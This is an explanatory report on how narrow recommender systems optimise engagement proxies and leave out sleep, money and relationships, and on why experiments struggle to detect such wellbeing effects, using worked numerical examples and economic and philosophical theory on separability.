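# Narrow recommender systems and the limits of optimising a single task for wellbeing

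## What does a recommender system optimise?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders a few items, such as posts, videos or products, for a person from a very large set. Social networks, music and film services, news sites and online shops all use them. Unlike a search engine, a recommender needs no query and can show a list as soon as someone opens the app. Each system has an objective, which is the quantity its builders train or tune it to maximise. This is usually something the company can count, such as clicks, purchases or minutes watched. The system is therefore narrow, in that it does one job inside one app, while the user's life also includes money, family and work.

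Narrow recommender systems are good at their single task. Nobody can look through a catalogue of millions of items, and search doesn't always help. Readers cannot search for news of an event they have not heard about, as Stray, Halevy and colleagues point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2024). In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) attribute the commercial value of recommenders to easier search and better matches between people and items.

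Some of the better evidence on how well recommender systems match people with titles comes from Netflix. A recommendation can raise viewing just by putting a title on the screen, so economists have to separate the effect of exposure from the effect of matching. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) does this with a model of viewers' choices, checked against an experiment that randomly altered the recommendations. Most of the extra viewing came from matching, and moderately popular titles gained the most. According to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), one reason is that the system already matches people with hits reliably, while very obscure titles generate too little data to match well. A viewer who finds a good documentary this way has gained something, but Netflix measured viewing, which doesn't show whether watching more is better for the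 viewer.

### From a catalogue to a screen

Stray and colleagues describe a structure that most large recommender systems share. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough search called candidate generation narrows a pool of what may be billions of items to between a few hundred and a few thousand. A slower model then scores each remaining item. A final step compares the top items with one another, mainly for variety, so that the user does not get the same sort of clip five times in a row.

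X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code, and *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces a single post through the 2025 version. The code gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers, and drops any more than 48 hours old. For each remaining post, a model predicts 15 probabilities, such as the chance that the user will like, reply to or repost it. A weighted sum combines these into one score, which multipliers then adjust. At the default settings, a stranger's reply keeps only 0.5625 of its score, because the code multiplies by 0.75 for replies and by 0.75 again for posts from outside the user's network. Finally, the software inserts advertisements and account suggestions among the ranked posts.

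Li and Gao (2026) stress in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that predicting reactions is very different from weighting them. A prediction can be checked against data, while a weight is the company's judgement of how much a reaction is worth. In 2023 X published weights of 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like, so one expected reply counted for as much as 27 expected likes. In August 2026 it published a new set, which lowered the weight for a reply to 5.0. The 2025 code that Bekavac and Mayer audited contains no live weights (all 30 ranking weights default to zero), so a reader can learn from it which reactions X predicts but not which ones it rewards.

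Engineers are now replacing parts of this pipeline with generative models, which produce recommendations piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. According to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026), such a model usually only supplies candidates, and a separate ranker still orders them. *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model at Yandex Music that replaced more than 15 candidate generators and the rankers behind them. The number of active users rose by 1.41%. The final order still comes from a sum of predicted scores with fixed weights.

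In the last step, the platform logs what it showed and what the user did, and trains the next version of its model on those records. Yandex updates its model continually from recent interactions. Luo and colleagues describe how a system that rarely shows someone a certain kind of video collects almost no evidence about whether that person would like it, and so may keep showing it rarely. Conversely, when someone watches cooking clips late at night, the platform records it, and later predictions will reflect it.

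### Three videos at one in the morning

Suppose a person is lying in bed at 1 a.m. with a video feed open, and has to be up at half past six. The feed has three candidates left to order. With a predicted amount *p* for each reaction and a weight *w* for each reaction, the ranking formula is

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

TikTok's scoring formula, in an internal document leaked in 2021 and partly reprinted by Gizmodo, had four terms: a like, a comment, the expected playing time, and whether the user would play the video at all. X's 2026 code also includes negative reactions, such as blocking, muting and reporting, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. The weights used here are invented: 1 for a like, 5 for a comment, 0.5 for each minute watched, and minus 10 for a tap on "not interested".

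| Video | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Expected minutes | Chance of "not interested" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking lesson | 0.10 | 0.01 | 3.0 | 0.01 | 1.55 |
| Celebrity quarrel | 0.06 | 0.12 | 2.0 | 0.05 | 1.16 |
| Breathing exercise | 0.20 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The cooking lesson scores 0.10 + 0.05 + 1.50 − 0.10 = 1.55, and nearly all of that comes from the minutes. The breathing exercise ranks last, although the viewer is twice as likely to like it as anything else on the list. If the company decides that conversation matters more, it might raise the weight on a comment from 5 to 15. With the same viewer and the same predictions, the quarrel would then score 2.36 and rank first, ahead of the cooking lesson at 1.65.

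### Four things "maximise" can mean

The common claim that a platform "maximises engagement" is ambiguous. Engagement means what a user does with an item, such as clicking, liking, buying or watching it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports a day of discussion among 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. It distinguishes four levels at which a company can pursue a metric.

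Companies optimise recommender systems at four levels. The highest is the company goal, such as daily active users or revenue. Below it, a team has a goal for a period of six to twelve months, and the company checks progress against a holdout, a group of users it keeps on the old version to measure the long-run effect of the team's changes. Each individual change goes through a launch test, typically an experiment of one or two weeks that compares clicks or views with and without the new feature. The lowest level is the ranking formula, which is the only one that operates on individual items. It combines predictions such as the probability that this user clicks on this video.

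TikTok's leaked document shows how the levels connect. Smith reported in *How TikTok reads your mind* that it listed four goals, including "user value" and "long-term user value". But the primary aim in the flowchart described by *What Makes TikTok Tick* was more daily active users. Time spent in the app and repeat visits drove that number, and likes, comments and video quality drove those. At the bottom of the chart, long-term user value was represented by a weighted sum of likes, comments and playing time.

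Each link in such a chain is an empirical guess that is hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to find the weights that would best retain users over the long run. Finding them by experiment would take many large, long trials, and in ordinary usage data the effect of the weights is hard to separate from differences between users. A change can also improve a short-term measure while worsening a long-term one. Facebook once removed some quality terms, such as the one against clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month those users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, so a short launch test would have favoured the change. After two years they were less active than other users.

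### What a company can measure

The same workshop sorted the available measurements into six kinds.

| Kind of signal | What it records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Whether a user keeps coming back over weeks or months | Daily or monthly active users |
| Engagement | What a user does with an item | Click, like, purchase, minutes watched |
| Quality score | A rating of the item itself, the same for every viewer | Spam score, informativeness score |
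| Item survey | A user's answer about one item | "Is this post worth your time?" |
| User survey | A user's answer about the platform, or about life in general | Satisfaction over the past week |
| User control | A setting that changes what appears later | Block, mute a word, "see less like this" |

Engagement dominates ranking partly because engagement data is so plentiful. Every session produces some, whereas surveys reach a small fraction of users and, on most platforms, only a few percent of people ever use the controls. Of the signals listed, only user surveys can easily measure anything outside the app, such as how someone's life is going, but the data they produce is sparse and noisy.

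Nearly all of these measurements are proxy metrics, measurable quantities that stand in for ones that matter but are hard to measure. Minutes watched, for example, stand in for enjoyment or interest. Stray and colleagues define engagement in similar terms, as behaviour in the normal course of use that designers think correlates with value to somebody. The correlation can weaken for mundane reasons. If older people read more slowly, time spent on an article will overstate how much they liked it.

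### What wellbeing is

This report is concerned with wellbeing, which is how well a person's life goes for that person overall. Philosophers disagree about what wellbeing consists in. They usually divide theories of it into three kinds, following Derek Parfit. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes Parfit's definitions, then argues for a broader classification.

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes Jeremy Bentham's simple version, in which the value of an experience depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is. On this view, a funny video counts in favour of a life, but every other pleasant or unpleasant hour also affects the balance, including a groggy afternoon at work.

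According to desire-fulfilment theories, what is best for people is whatever would best fulfil their desires throughout their lives. A viewer who wants the next clip at 1 a.m. may also want to be awake for tomorrow's meeting and, perhaps more than either, to be a patient parent at breakfast. Tapping on the clip is evidence of the first desire but provides little information about the other two.

Objective-list theories count certain things as good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Lists vary, but health and knowledge are common candidates. The psychologist Martin Seligman's list includes relationships, meaning and accomplishment.

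On all three accounts, wellbeing is the sum of pleasures, satisfied desires or goods across a whole life. Some philosophers think the order matters too, so that a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that declines, even if the totals are the same. A single session in a video feed or a shop includes too little of a person's life to show how well that life is going.

### What the objective leaves out

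Stray and colleagues note that optimisation for revenue, or more precisely profit, is furthest along in online shops. Advertising uses similar measures. Sun and Liu (2026), in *OneRanker*, judged a system at Tencent partly by gross merchandise value, the total price of the goods sold, which rose by 1.34%. In another invented example, a shop ranks products by the chance of a sale times the profit on it, and a customer has £60 to last until payday. Headphones with a 4% chance of selling and a £30 profit score £1.20, while a phone charger with a 10% chance and a £3 profit scores 30p, so the headphones go at the top of the page. If the customer buys them, every measure the shop tracks that evening improves, even though the customer is short of money for groceries by Thursday.

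An omitted attribute is something the user cares about that has no term in the objective, such as the customer's tight budget or the viewer's sleep. This problem is different from a bad proxy, because even if a company replaced minutes watched with a perfect measure of enjoyment, the objective would still leave out sleep. The system can also have the relevant information without solving the problem. Time of day is a common input to recommenders, so the feed may well have a record that it is 1 a.m., but it uses the hour only to predict what the viewer will watch.

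Adding the missing term for lost sleep reverses the order of the three videos. If each minute awake subtracts 0.8 points and the original weights stay the same, the cooking lesson falls from 1.55 to −0.85, the quarrel from 1.16 to −0.44 and the breathing exercise from 0.65 to −0.15. Every score is now below zero, so the best choice is to show this person no video, which a formula that only ranks videos against one another cannot recommend.

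## Why are sleep, relationships and later wellbeing missing from its view?

When people say that a recommender system cannot see someone's sleep, they can mean three different things. The company may have no record of it, such as when the viewer in the 1 a.m. example finally fell asleep. It may have a relevant record, such as the time of every tap, but no term for sleep in the objective. Or its staff may know that late viewing leaves people tired but keep the objective the same. Better data would help with a missing record, and adding a term for sleep to the objective would make use of an existing one. When staff already know, more data won't solve the problem, because someone has to decide to accept less watch time.

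### What a feed does with the hour

Engineers have long wanted recommenders to take the time of day into account. *Latent Cross*, a paper from Google, mentions a large body of research on how time, location and other context affect recommendations. In *Long-Term Interest Clock*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe how ByteDance's app Douyin Music uses the time of day. For each candidate song, the software searches about ten thousand of the listener's past actions and keeps the 100 that match best, based on how similar the songs are and how close the times of day are. A song played at 11 p.m. last month counts as two hours away from 1 a.m. tonight. The predictions for 1 a.m. therefore give more weight to what the listener did around that time on other nights.

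ByteDance tested the method for more than a month and judged it mainly by active days, but also checked likes, dislikes, plays and completed plays. Active days rose by 0.122%, compared with a usual improvement of around 0.05%. *Interest Clock* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that an earlier version raised time in the app by 0.758%. None of these measures distinguishes a song played at 1 a.m. from one played at 1 p.m. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues expect people to want calmer music late at night, and calm music may well help a listener fall asleep. But if it kept the listener awake for another half hour, the extra plays would still have counted as a success.

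The earlier video feed example works the same way. Suppose the original model ignored the time of day, and a better one learns that people watch breathing exercises for longer after midnight. The exercise's expected viewing time rises from one minute to four. At half a point per minute, this raises its score from 0.65 to 2.15 and moves it from last place to first. The viewer may be better off, but the exercise ranks first because of the extra expected minutes.

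Platforms can take the time of day into account when they want to. The one that Luo and colleagues studied boosted sleep reminders only between 1 and 5 a.m. In February 2026, the European Commission found preliminarily that TikTok's assessment of its own risks had disregarded how long minors use the app at night (European Commission, 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*). A Commission spokesperson called TikTok "by far" the most used platform after midnight among 13- to 18-year-olds in the EU (*TikTok to challenge categorically false DSA addictive design findings*). TikTok called the Commission's preliminary findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

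Outsiders have more trouble documenting cases where staff know something but the objective stays the same, because the evidence is in internal documents. One fairly clear case concerns post quality rather than wellbeing. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis at Facebook which found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to score as low quality. They say the company decided in 2021 to stop promoting political posts for their predicted comments and shares.

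Companies sometimes do change their systems in response to what they know. *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) describes how YouTube concluded that longer viewing did not always mean a positive experience, began surveying viewers, and used their answers in its ranking. Facebook told investors that changes to its video recommendations in late 2017 had reduced time spent by roughly 5%, or 50 million hours a day.

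### Where the records stop

Even a company that wanted to count sleep would have trouble measuring it, because a video app's records end when the viewer closes the app. Someone who closes it at 1:40 may be asleep by 1:45, reading the news elsewhere, or arguing with a partner. Stray describes the same limit at Facebook, which chose "meaningful social interactions" as a goal because research linked them to wellbeing. Any effect on wellbeing itself happened outside Facebook, where the company could not observe it. Logs can sometimes put an upper limit on sleep, since someone who closes the app at 1:40 and opens it again at 6:35 has had less than five hours to sleep. But this works only for people who use the app last thing at night and first thing in the morning, and it doesn't show how their relationships are going.

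Many effects also appear after the company has stopped measuring. When YouTube stopped recommending "trashy" tabloid-style videos, watch time fell by half a percent in the first three weeks, but after three months it was higher than before. Watch time is about the easiest thing for YouTube to measure, and it still took months to see that the change had increased it. A friendship might take years to fade because someone has stopped answering messages, and by then the company will have replaced that version of the recommender many times.

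Sleep responds faster than friendship does, but a launch test of a week or two is still too short to measure some aspects of it. *Avoiding variability in sleep variability assessments* (Soon and Chee, 2026) discusses a study of more than 10,000 people who wore sleep trackers. Three to seven nights were enough to estimate how long a person sleeps on average, but estimating how much their sleep varies from night to night took six to ten weeks. Researchers have linked irregular sleep to heart disease and cognitive decline, and a feed that keeps someone up late on only some nights would make their sleep more irregular.

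A bad night also has many possible causes. The viewer may have slept badly because of the videos, coffee, a sick child or worry about tomorrow's meeting, and that worry may even be why they opened the feed. In the insomnia study *From night-to-night and from person-to-person*, participants' sleep time varied by an average of 75 minutes from night to night. *A Narrative Review of Screen Time and Wellbeing among Adolescents* cites a study of 12 European countries in which each extra hour of screen time was associated with 4.2 minutes less sleep. The studies covered different groups of people, and an association doesn't prove that screens caused the loss, but the figures give a rough sense of scale. Nobody could detect a four-minute difference in their own sleep when it varies that much from night to night.

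### Other apps and other people

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) reports that American teenagers spend about eight hours a day on screen media, including roughly an hour and a half on social media. Suppose five apps share a teenager's last hour awake, with 12 minutes each. Each company can say that its share is small. If one app switches itself off at midnight and the teenager spends those 12 minutes on the other four, bedtime doesn't move, and even a well-run experiment by that company would find no effect on sleep. All five companies could run the same experiment and find no effect, although switching off all five apps together would give the teenager up to an hour more sleep.

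Some of the harm falls on people the company isn't measuring. A viewer's phone can wake their partner at night, and a tired viewer can be short-tempered with their child at breakfast, even if neither the partner nor the child has an account. Cunningham and colleagues note that the platforms' long experiments with chronological feeds measured effects only on viewers, not on their friends or the people who make the posts. Stray compares this with a navigation system that routes cars down a formerly quiet street, where the residents may never have opened the app. He discusses a proposal to compare users with non-users before and after a change to the algorithm. But if a non-user loses sleep alongside a user, the difference between them shrinks, and the harm looks smaller than it is.

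People who leave drop out of the data. Suppose 1,000 users all rate their lives at 7 out of 10. A change to the feed lowers the ratings of 100 of them to 4, and they delete the app. The true average is now 6.7, but a survey of the remaining users still gives 7.0. The company tracks retention closely, so it will notice that it has lost 100 users, but it won't learn how they are doing. The survey can also miss improvements in wellbeing, if people are happier after leaving the app.

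### How many people would an experiment need?

If people are randomly assigned to the old or new feed, both groups will on average have similar numbers of coffee drinkers and parents of sick children, so these differences won't bias the comparison. But people within each group will still vary, and only a large enough experiment can detect the feed's effect despite that variation.

Suppose a company gives *n* people a new ranking formula and another *n* people the old one, then asks everyone how satisfied they are with life on a scale from 0 to 10. The answers have a standard deviation σ, which measures how widely they spread around their average. The new formula shifts the average by *d* standard deviations. Even if it had no effect, the two groups' averages would differ by chance, typically by about σ√(2/*n*), which is the standard error of the difference.

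Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, and want an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is real. This second figure is the experiment's power. To satisfy both, the true effect has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. In units of standard deviations, that means

*d* = 2.80 × √(2/*n*), and so *n* = 2 × 2.80² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*².

The last column of the table assumes a standard deviation of 2 points.

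| Effect in standard deviations | People needed in each group | Shift on a 0–10 scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 0.1 points |
| 0.03 | 17,400 | 0.06 points |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 0.02 points |
| 0.001 | 15.7 million | 0.002 points |

Halving the size of the effect to be detected quadruples the number of people who must answer the survey. If only 2% of people respond, detecting an effect of 0.03 requires asking 870,000 people in each group, and detecting an effect of 0.01 requires asking nearly eight million. Those who respond may also differ from those who don't.

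The same formula gives a rough sample size for a sleep experiment. If an hour of screen time actually shortened sleep by 4.2 minutes, a change to the feed that added one minute of viewing would shorten it by about four seconds. To detect that difference against night-to-night variation of 75 minutes, a company would need one night's sleep data from about 18 million people in each group. Differences between people would raise that number, and recording more nights per person would lower it.

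*Personalized Tree-Based Progressive Regression Model for Watch-Time Prediction in Short Video Recommendation* (2025) reports an ordinary launch test at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 400 million daily users. For a week, 20% of traffic went to a new model and 20% to the old one. Watch time was the main measure, and the only constraints were response speed and computing cost. If the company split its traffic evenly by user, each group had about 80 million people, enough to detect a change in watch time of about 0.0004 standard deviations. A survey with 17,400 people in each group can reliably detect only effects at least roughly 70 times that size. A company could therefore correctly conclude that a change slightly increases watch time without knowing that it also causes a much larger loss of wellbeing.

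Researchers can avoid surveys by measuring something people already produce, such as their posts. For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from some users' feeds. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, then counted the positive and negative words in those users' own posts. With about 155,000 people in each group, they detected effects of up to 0.02 standard deviations. The paper prints one effect as 0.001, which looks like a misprint because groups of that size could hardly have detected it and the paper's own test statistic implies about 0.01.

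Counting words is easy, but it is a doubtful measure of how people felt, and it covers only people who write. Kramer and colleagues found that people who saw fewer emotional posts went on to write less, but they included only users who posted at least once during the week of the study, so their results left out anyone who stopped posting for that whole week.

### When an experiment finds nothing

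A workshop reported by Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Most don't detectably change even satisfaction with the platform. One Facebook document described such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare its new "meaningful social interactions" ranking with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in general wellbeing.

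The survey was large enough to rule out some effects. If its respondents were split evenly between the two groups, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.018 standard deviations and a better chance of detecting a larger one, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. If the estimate had been exactly zero, the usual margin of error would have been about 0.012 standard deviations in either direction. Across a billion users, with a standard deviation of 2 points, that range runs from the equivalent of 12 million people each falling two points on the 0–10 scale to the equivalent of 12 million each rising two points.

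Platforms already multiply small effects on their own metrics by large audiences. *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation* (2026) equates a 0.162% gain in retention with about a million additional daily users. Kramer and colleagues, quoted in *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment*, made a similar argument about emotion, saying that small effects can have "large aggregated consequences". That is true, but the video platform had measured its 0.162% gain. Multiplying by a billion can show that a small, known harm is large in total, but not that a harm exists when the experiment hasn't found one.

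An average can also hide a larger effect on some users. An average loss of 0.01 might be a loss of 0.1 for a tenth of users and nothing for everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which may be fine for many people but bad for someone with an eating disorder. If the company knew which tenth to survey, it would need only about 1,570 people in each group to detect the loss, instead of the 157,000 needed to detect the average loss across all users.

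Small changes may also add up over time. Stray quotes a YouTube executive's account of engineers looking for changes that raised watch time by as little as 0.2%, and finding around 150 in 2016. At 0.2% each, those would compound to about 35%. Suppose, for illustration, that each change also lowered users' wellbeing by 0.001 standard deviations. Testing any one of them would take 15.7 million survey answers per group. Testing all 150 together, against a holdout group that had received none of them, would take about 700 per group, because the combined effect would be 0.15. Facebook's 2018 survey tested a bundle of changes in this way, and its null result is decent evidence against an effect near that size from those changes over six months.

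### What a shop can and cannot record

Online shops have similarly little information about their customers' finances. In the earlier example, a customer with £60 to last until payday bought a pair of headphones. The shop records the purchase and any return, but not the customer's bank balance or debts. It learns of regret only if the customer acts on it, and many people keep things they wish they hadn't bought because they have thrown away the box or can't face the post office queue. The shop's records may include other signs of strain, such as a declined card or a switch to paying in instalments, that its objective leaves out. Even if staff find that instalment buyers tend to end up in difficulty, they can still leave the ranking as it is.

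The other obstacles also apply to the shop. It might accept returns for 30 days, while the customer pays credit card interest for a year. Rent, car repairs and other shops add to the same overdraft, which the customer may share with a partner who has never visited the site. A customer who runs out of credit stops buying, and in the shop's data looks much like one who has found a cheaper shop. If customers' debts have a standard deviation of £2,000 and a new ranking formula adds £5 to the average, the effect is 0.0025 standard deviations. To detect it, the shop would need about 2.5 million people in each group, all willing to disclose what they owe.

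Some omitted attributes, such as carbon emissions, are easier for a shop to include when it ranks products. No database of carbon footprints covers the millions of products that a large retailer sells, but Stray suggests that machine learning might estimate the missing ones from a much smaller set of examples. The shop could then use the same estimate for a pair of headphones for every customer, whereas whether buying them was a mistake depends on who bought them and what else that person needed the money for.

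## When can one part of a life be improved on its own?

Someone who has already decided to spend £30 on headphones is better off with the better £30 pair, however much rent they owe. The rent only affects whether they should spend the £30 at all. Since the 1940s, economists have studied when a large decision can be split up like this, so that a person can get one part right while ignoring the rest, and their answer applies to time as well as money.

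### Separate parts and fixed budgets

Divide a person's life into *n* parts, such as videos, sleep, work and friends. Let *x*₁ stand for everything in the first part (which videos, and for how long), *x*₂ for everything in the second, and so on. The parts are separable if a formula of this form describes the person's wellbeing:

wellbeing = *F*(*u*₁(*x*₁), *u*₂(*x*₂), …, *u*ₙ(*x*ₙ))

Each *u* measures how well one part of a life is going, and *F* combines these numbers into wellbeing. *F* rises whenever one of them rises and the others stay the same, so a change that raises only *u*₁ must raise wellbeing. In practice, a part can be improved on its own if nothing outside it could reverse the ranking of the options inside it. *F* can be a sum, but it could also multiply the enjoyment of a film by how rested the viewer is, so that a good film does less for a tired person than for a rested one,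 but still does some good.

Someone can safely improve one part of a life on its own if the parts are separable and something outside that part fixes its share of time and money. Separability alone isn't enough, because a change to one part can also take time or money from the others.

The idea comes from research on household budgets. Strotz (1957), in *The Empirical Implications of a Utility Tree*, described people who first divide their income among branches such as food and clothing, then spend each branch's money without considering the others. This is sensible if their preferences are separable. Strotz took the familiarity of the habit as evidence that people have such preferences, but didn't test this statistically. Gorman (1959), in *Separable Utility and Aggregation*, studied when people could divide their income among branches knowing only an overall price for each, rather than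 the price of every item.

*Budgeting, Decentralization, and Aggregation* (Blackorby, Primont and Russell, 1975) explains that setting a budget for each branch of spending and then spending that budget require different conditions. Separable preferences are necessary and sufficient for the second step. The first step requires more, because even with separable preferences, an overall price for each branch is enough to set the budgets only in special cases, such as when each branch's money always goes on the same mix of goods, whatever the amount.

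A narrow recommender system chooses videos to fill a viewer's time, but how much time the viewer should spend watching depends on what else they could be doing. A playlist for a 45-minute exercise class comes close to the ideal case for improving one part of a life on its own. The class length is fixed, so the playlist's designers can't increase the minutes played and have to judge it by something else, such as whether people liked the music.

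### Four hours in an evening

In an invented example, a viewer has four hours left in the evening and splits them between *v* hours of video and *r* hours of rest. The evening adds 2√*v* + 3√*r* to the viewer's wellbeing. Because of the square roots, the first hour of either activity adds more than the second. More video adds wellbeing at a rate of 1/√*v* per hour, and more rest at 1.5/√*r*. At the best split these rates are equal, so *r* is 2.25 times *v*.

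Now the recommender improves, and the 2 in front of √*v* becomes 2.5.

| Evening | Hours of video | Hours of rest | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original videos, best split | 1.23 | 2.77 | 7.21 |
| Better videos, same split | 1.23 | 2.77 | 7.77 |
| Better videos, new best split | 1.64 | 2.36 | 7.81 |
| Better videos, long session | 3.50 | 0.50 | 6.80 |

In the long session, the viewer is worse off than with the original videos, even though the videos are better and the two parts are separable. The harm comes from the system taking more of the viewer's time. The video term more than doubles, from 2.22 to 4.68, so a company that measured only enjoyment of its videos would see a large improvement. By the end, another minute of rest would do the viewer about three times as much good as another minute of video.

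The better videos do justify about 25 more minutes of viewing, and the viewer remains better off than with the original videos until the session reaches about three hours and eight minutes.

These figures also depend on what the viewer would otherwise do. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) contrasts a student who is putting off revision for an important exam with someone who would otherwise spend their free time doomscrolling. A platform that keeps the second person watching something worthwhile may be helping them. If the alternative to video in the four-hour example were worth only √*r* instead of 3√*r*, the best split would include 3.45 hours of video, and the long session would be almost exactly right. A system that measures only the video term would produce the same measurement in both cases.

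The example has only two activities, a case that Gorman's theorem did not cover but *Two-stage budgeting* (Blackorby and Russell, 1996) later did. The viewer needs just two summary numbers, one for video and one for rest, to find the best split, but people rarely know such numbers about their own evenings.

### When one part changes another

Fixing the budget doesn't help if separability fails, meaning that the best choice in one part of life depends on the other parts. Suppose a viewer has one hour, and the feed can offer a thriller worth 5 points of enjoyment or a nature documentary worth 4. The thriller makes it harder to fall asleep, so rest afterwards is worth only 4 points, compared with 6 after the documentary. Counting both enjoyment and rest, the documentary is better by 10 to 9. For someone about to start a night shift, with no sleep to lose, the thriller is better by 5 to 4. A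 score based only on the videos can't rank them correctly for both people, and a time limit wouldn't help because both videos last an hour.

Blackorby and colleagues describe a household with similar connections. Clothes and housing both provide warmth, and dining out provides both food and recreation. A shopper can still choose well within one category, but only by knowing prices and spending in the categories that contribute to it. Blackorby and colleagues compare goods like shelter to public goods, because shelter can provide warmth without being used up. Sleep is similar, since the same night's sleep helps with work, patience at breakfast and enjoyment of a film the next evening.

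Household data also show that spending is not separable from work. Meghir and Browning (1991), in *The Effects of Male and Female Labor Supply on Commodity Demands*, used six years of British survey data to test whether work affects how households divide their spending among seven kinds of goods. If spending were separable from work, working hours would make no difference once prices and the total budget were known. They rejected separability, even after allowing for the possibility that people choose their working hours and purchases together. Strotz's shopper may be able to choose food without considering the clothing budget, but apparently not without considering work.

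A feed can also reduce the value of time with other people. Research cited in *Parental views on their children's smartphone use during personal and relational activities* links phone use during time together with lower relationship satisfaction, both between friends and between romantic partners. This may be because unhappy couples use their phones more often. But if phone use is part of the cause, watching ten minutes of video at dinner could harm a couple more than just losing ten minutes of conversation.

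Recommendations may even change what someone enjoys. In the four-hour evening example, the viewer might get less out of resting after months of short clips, so that rest is worth 2√*r* instead of 3√*r*. The best split would then be 2.44 hours of video and 1.56 hours of rest. The viewer may sensibly choose exactly that, but wellbeing would be 6.40, well below the 7.21 with worse videos and the old tastes. Alternatively, the viewer may want rest less even though it would still do just as much good. The same split would then give 7.65, which is better than 7.21 but below the possible 7.81. The company's logs would look identical in both cases because the viewer watches for the same amount of time.

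### Does wellbeing add up?

Some philosophers think the value of a whole can differ from the sum of its parts' values even when the parts don't affect one another. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics* (1903), the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore argues that being conscious of something beautiful is very valuable, although a beautiful object nobody sees has little value and bare consciousness may have little too. He calls such wholes organic. On his view, each part keeps the same value wherever it occurs, and the extra value belongs to the whole.

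*Two Kinds of Holism about Values* (2007) contrasts Moore's view with Jonathan Dancy's view that the parts themselves can change in value. If Moore is right, a company could score every video correctly and go wrong only by adding up the scores. Dancy's view implies that a video may have no correct score independent of the kind of evening it belongs to.

Moore's principle may not apply to wellbeing, though. Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, points out that it concerns how good something is for the world, which can differ from how good it is for a person. Enjoying someone else's pain might make the world worse but leave the person enjoying it better off. Zimmerman also doubts that such pleasure is an organic whole. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, describes a version of this reply in which merely "being pleased" is too incompletely specified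 to have any value. Only pleasure in something particular can be good or bad, so the bad whole contains no good part.

In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), J. David Velleman imagines two lives that each contain ten years of troubled marriage followed by contentment. In one, the couple divorce and the person is happy with someone else. In the other, the first marriage recovers, and the bad years become the foundation of the later happiness. Velleman thinks the second life may be better, even if the two go equally well from day to day. He also attributes the appeal of lives that improve over time to how their events are connected, since a politician's late election victory can redeem years of struggle in a way that a lottery win could not.

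Velleman's argument also applies to parts of a life at a single time, such as finances, health and mood, which people often judge separately. Two people with the same assets and debts count as equally well off financially, even if one is too ill to enjoy the money. Because these separate judgements ignore how money and health interact, adding them together doesn't give overall wellbeing. A rating of how satisfied someone is with a video app has the same limitation. Velleman would ignore a person's financial interests where they conflict with that person's interests as a whole. But he treats wellbeing at a particular moment as a real good that the person's interests over a whole life don't automatically override. On his account, the pleasure of a funny clip at 1 a.m. still counts, even if it is part of a bad week.

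Defenders of addition have several replies. On variety, Heathwood mentions the reply that a life of identical days may seem worse only because sameness causes boredom, which already makes the days worse. In *A new well-being atomism*, Hersch and Weltman (2022) reply more generally by counting three things in the value of each moment: what is good in the moment, what the past adds to it, and what the person expects or could expect from the future. A Nobel Prize is then worth more on the day someone receives it because of the years of work behind it. The same method could give extra value to the happy years of a marriage that recovered, and the value of a life is still the sum of its moments.

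This dispute matters less for recommender systems than it might seem. Hersch and Weltman add up the value of moments, but they do so by letting tonight's value depend on the past and on expectations about the future, and a video app has no record of most of that. Separability requires *u*₁ to depend on *x*₁ alone, which it doesn't in their theory. Hedonists can add up moments without this dependence, but they still have to count tomorrow's groggy afternoon if tonight's thriller causes it.

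### Bakers and booksellers

Shops, like narrow recommender systems, serve one part of a person's life. Bakers know little about their customers' sleep or debts, and nobody expects them to have a theory of wellbeing. A bookseller will sell a novel that keeps someone up until three in the morning. This works because customers decide for themselves how much bread to buy and when to stop reading. If a recommender system is just another shop, it is hard to see why it should have to consider the rest of its users' lives.

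The four-hour example supports this objection. A viewer who chooses the split well cannot lose from better videos, because the old split is still available and now gives 7.77. The best split must give at least that. The same reasoning works when the parts affect one another, as long as customers correctly judge all the effects of their choices and keep control of those choices. The budget doesn't have to be fixed from outside if the customer sets it well.

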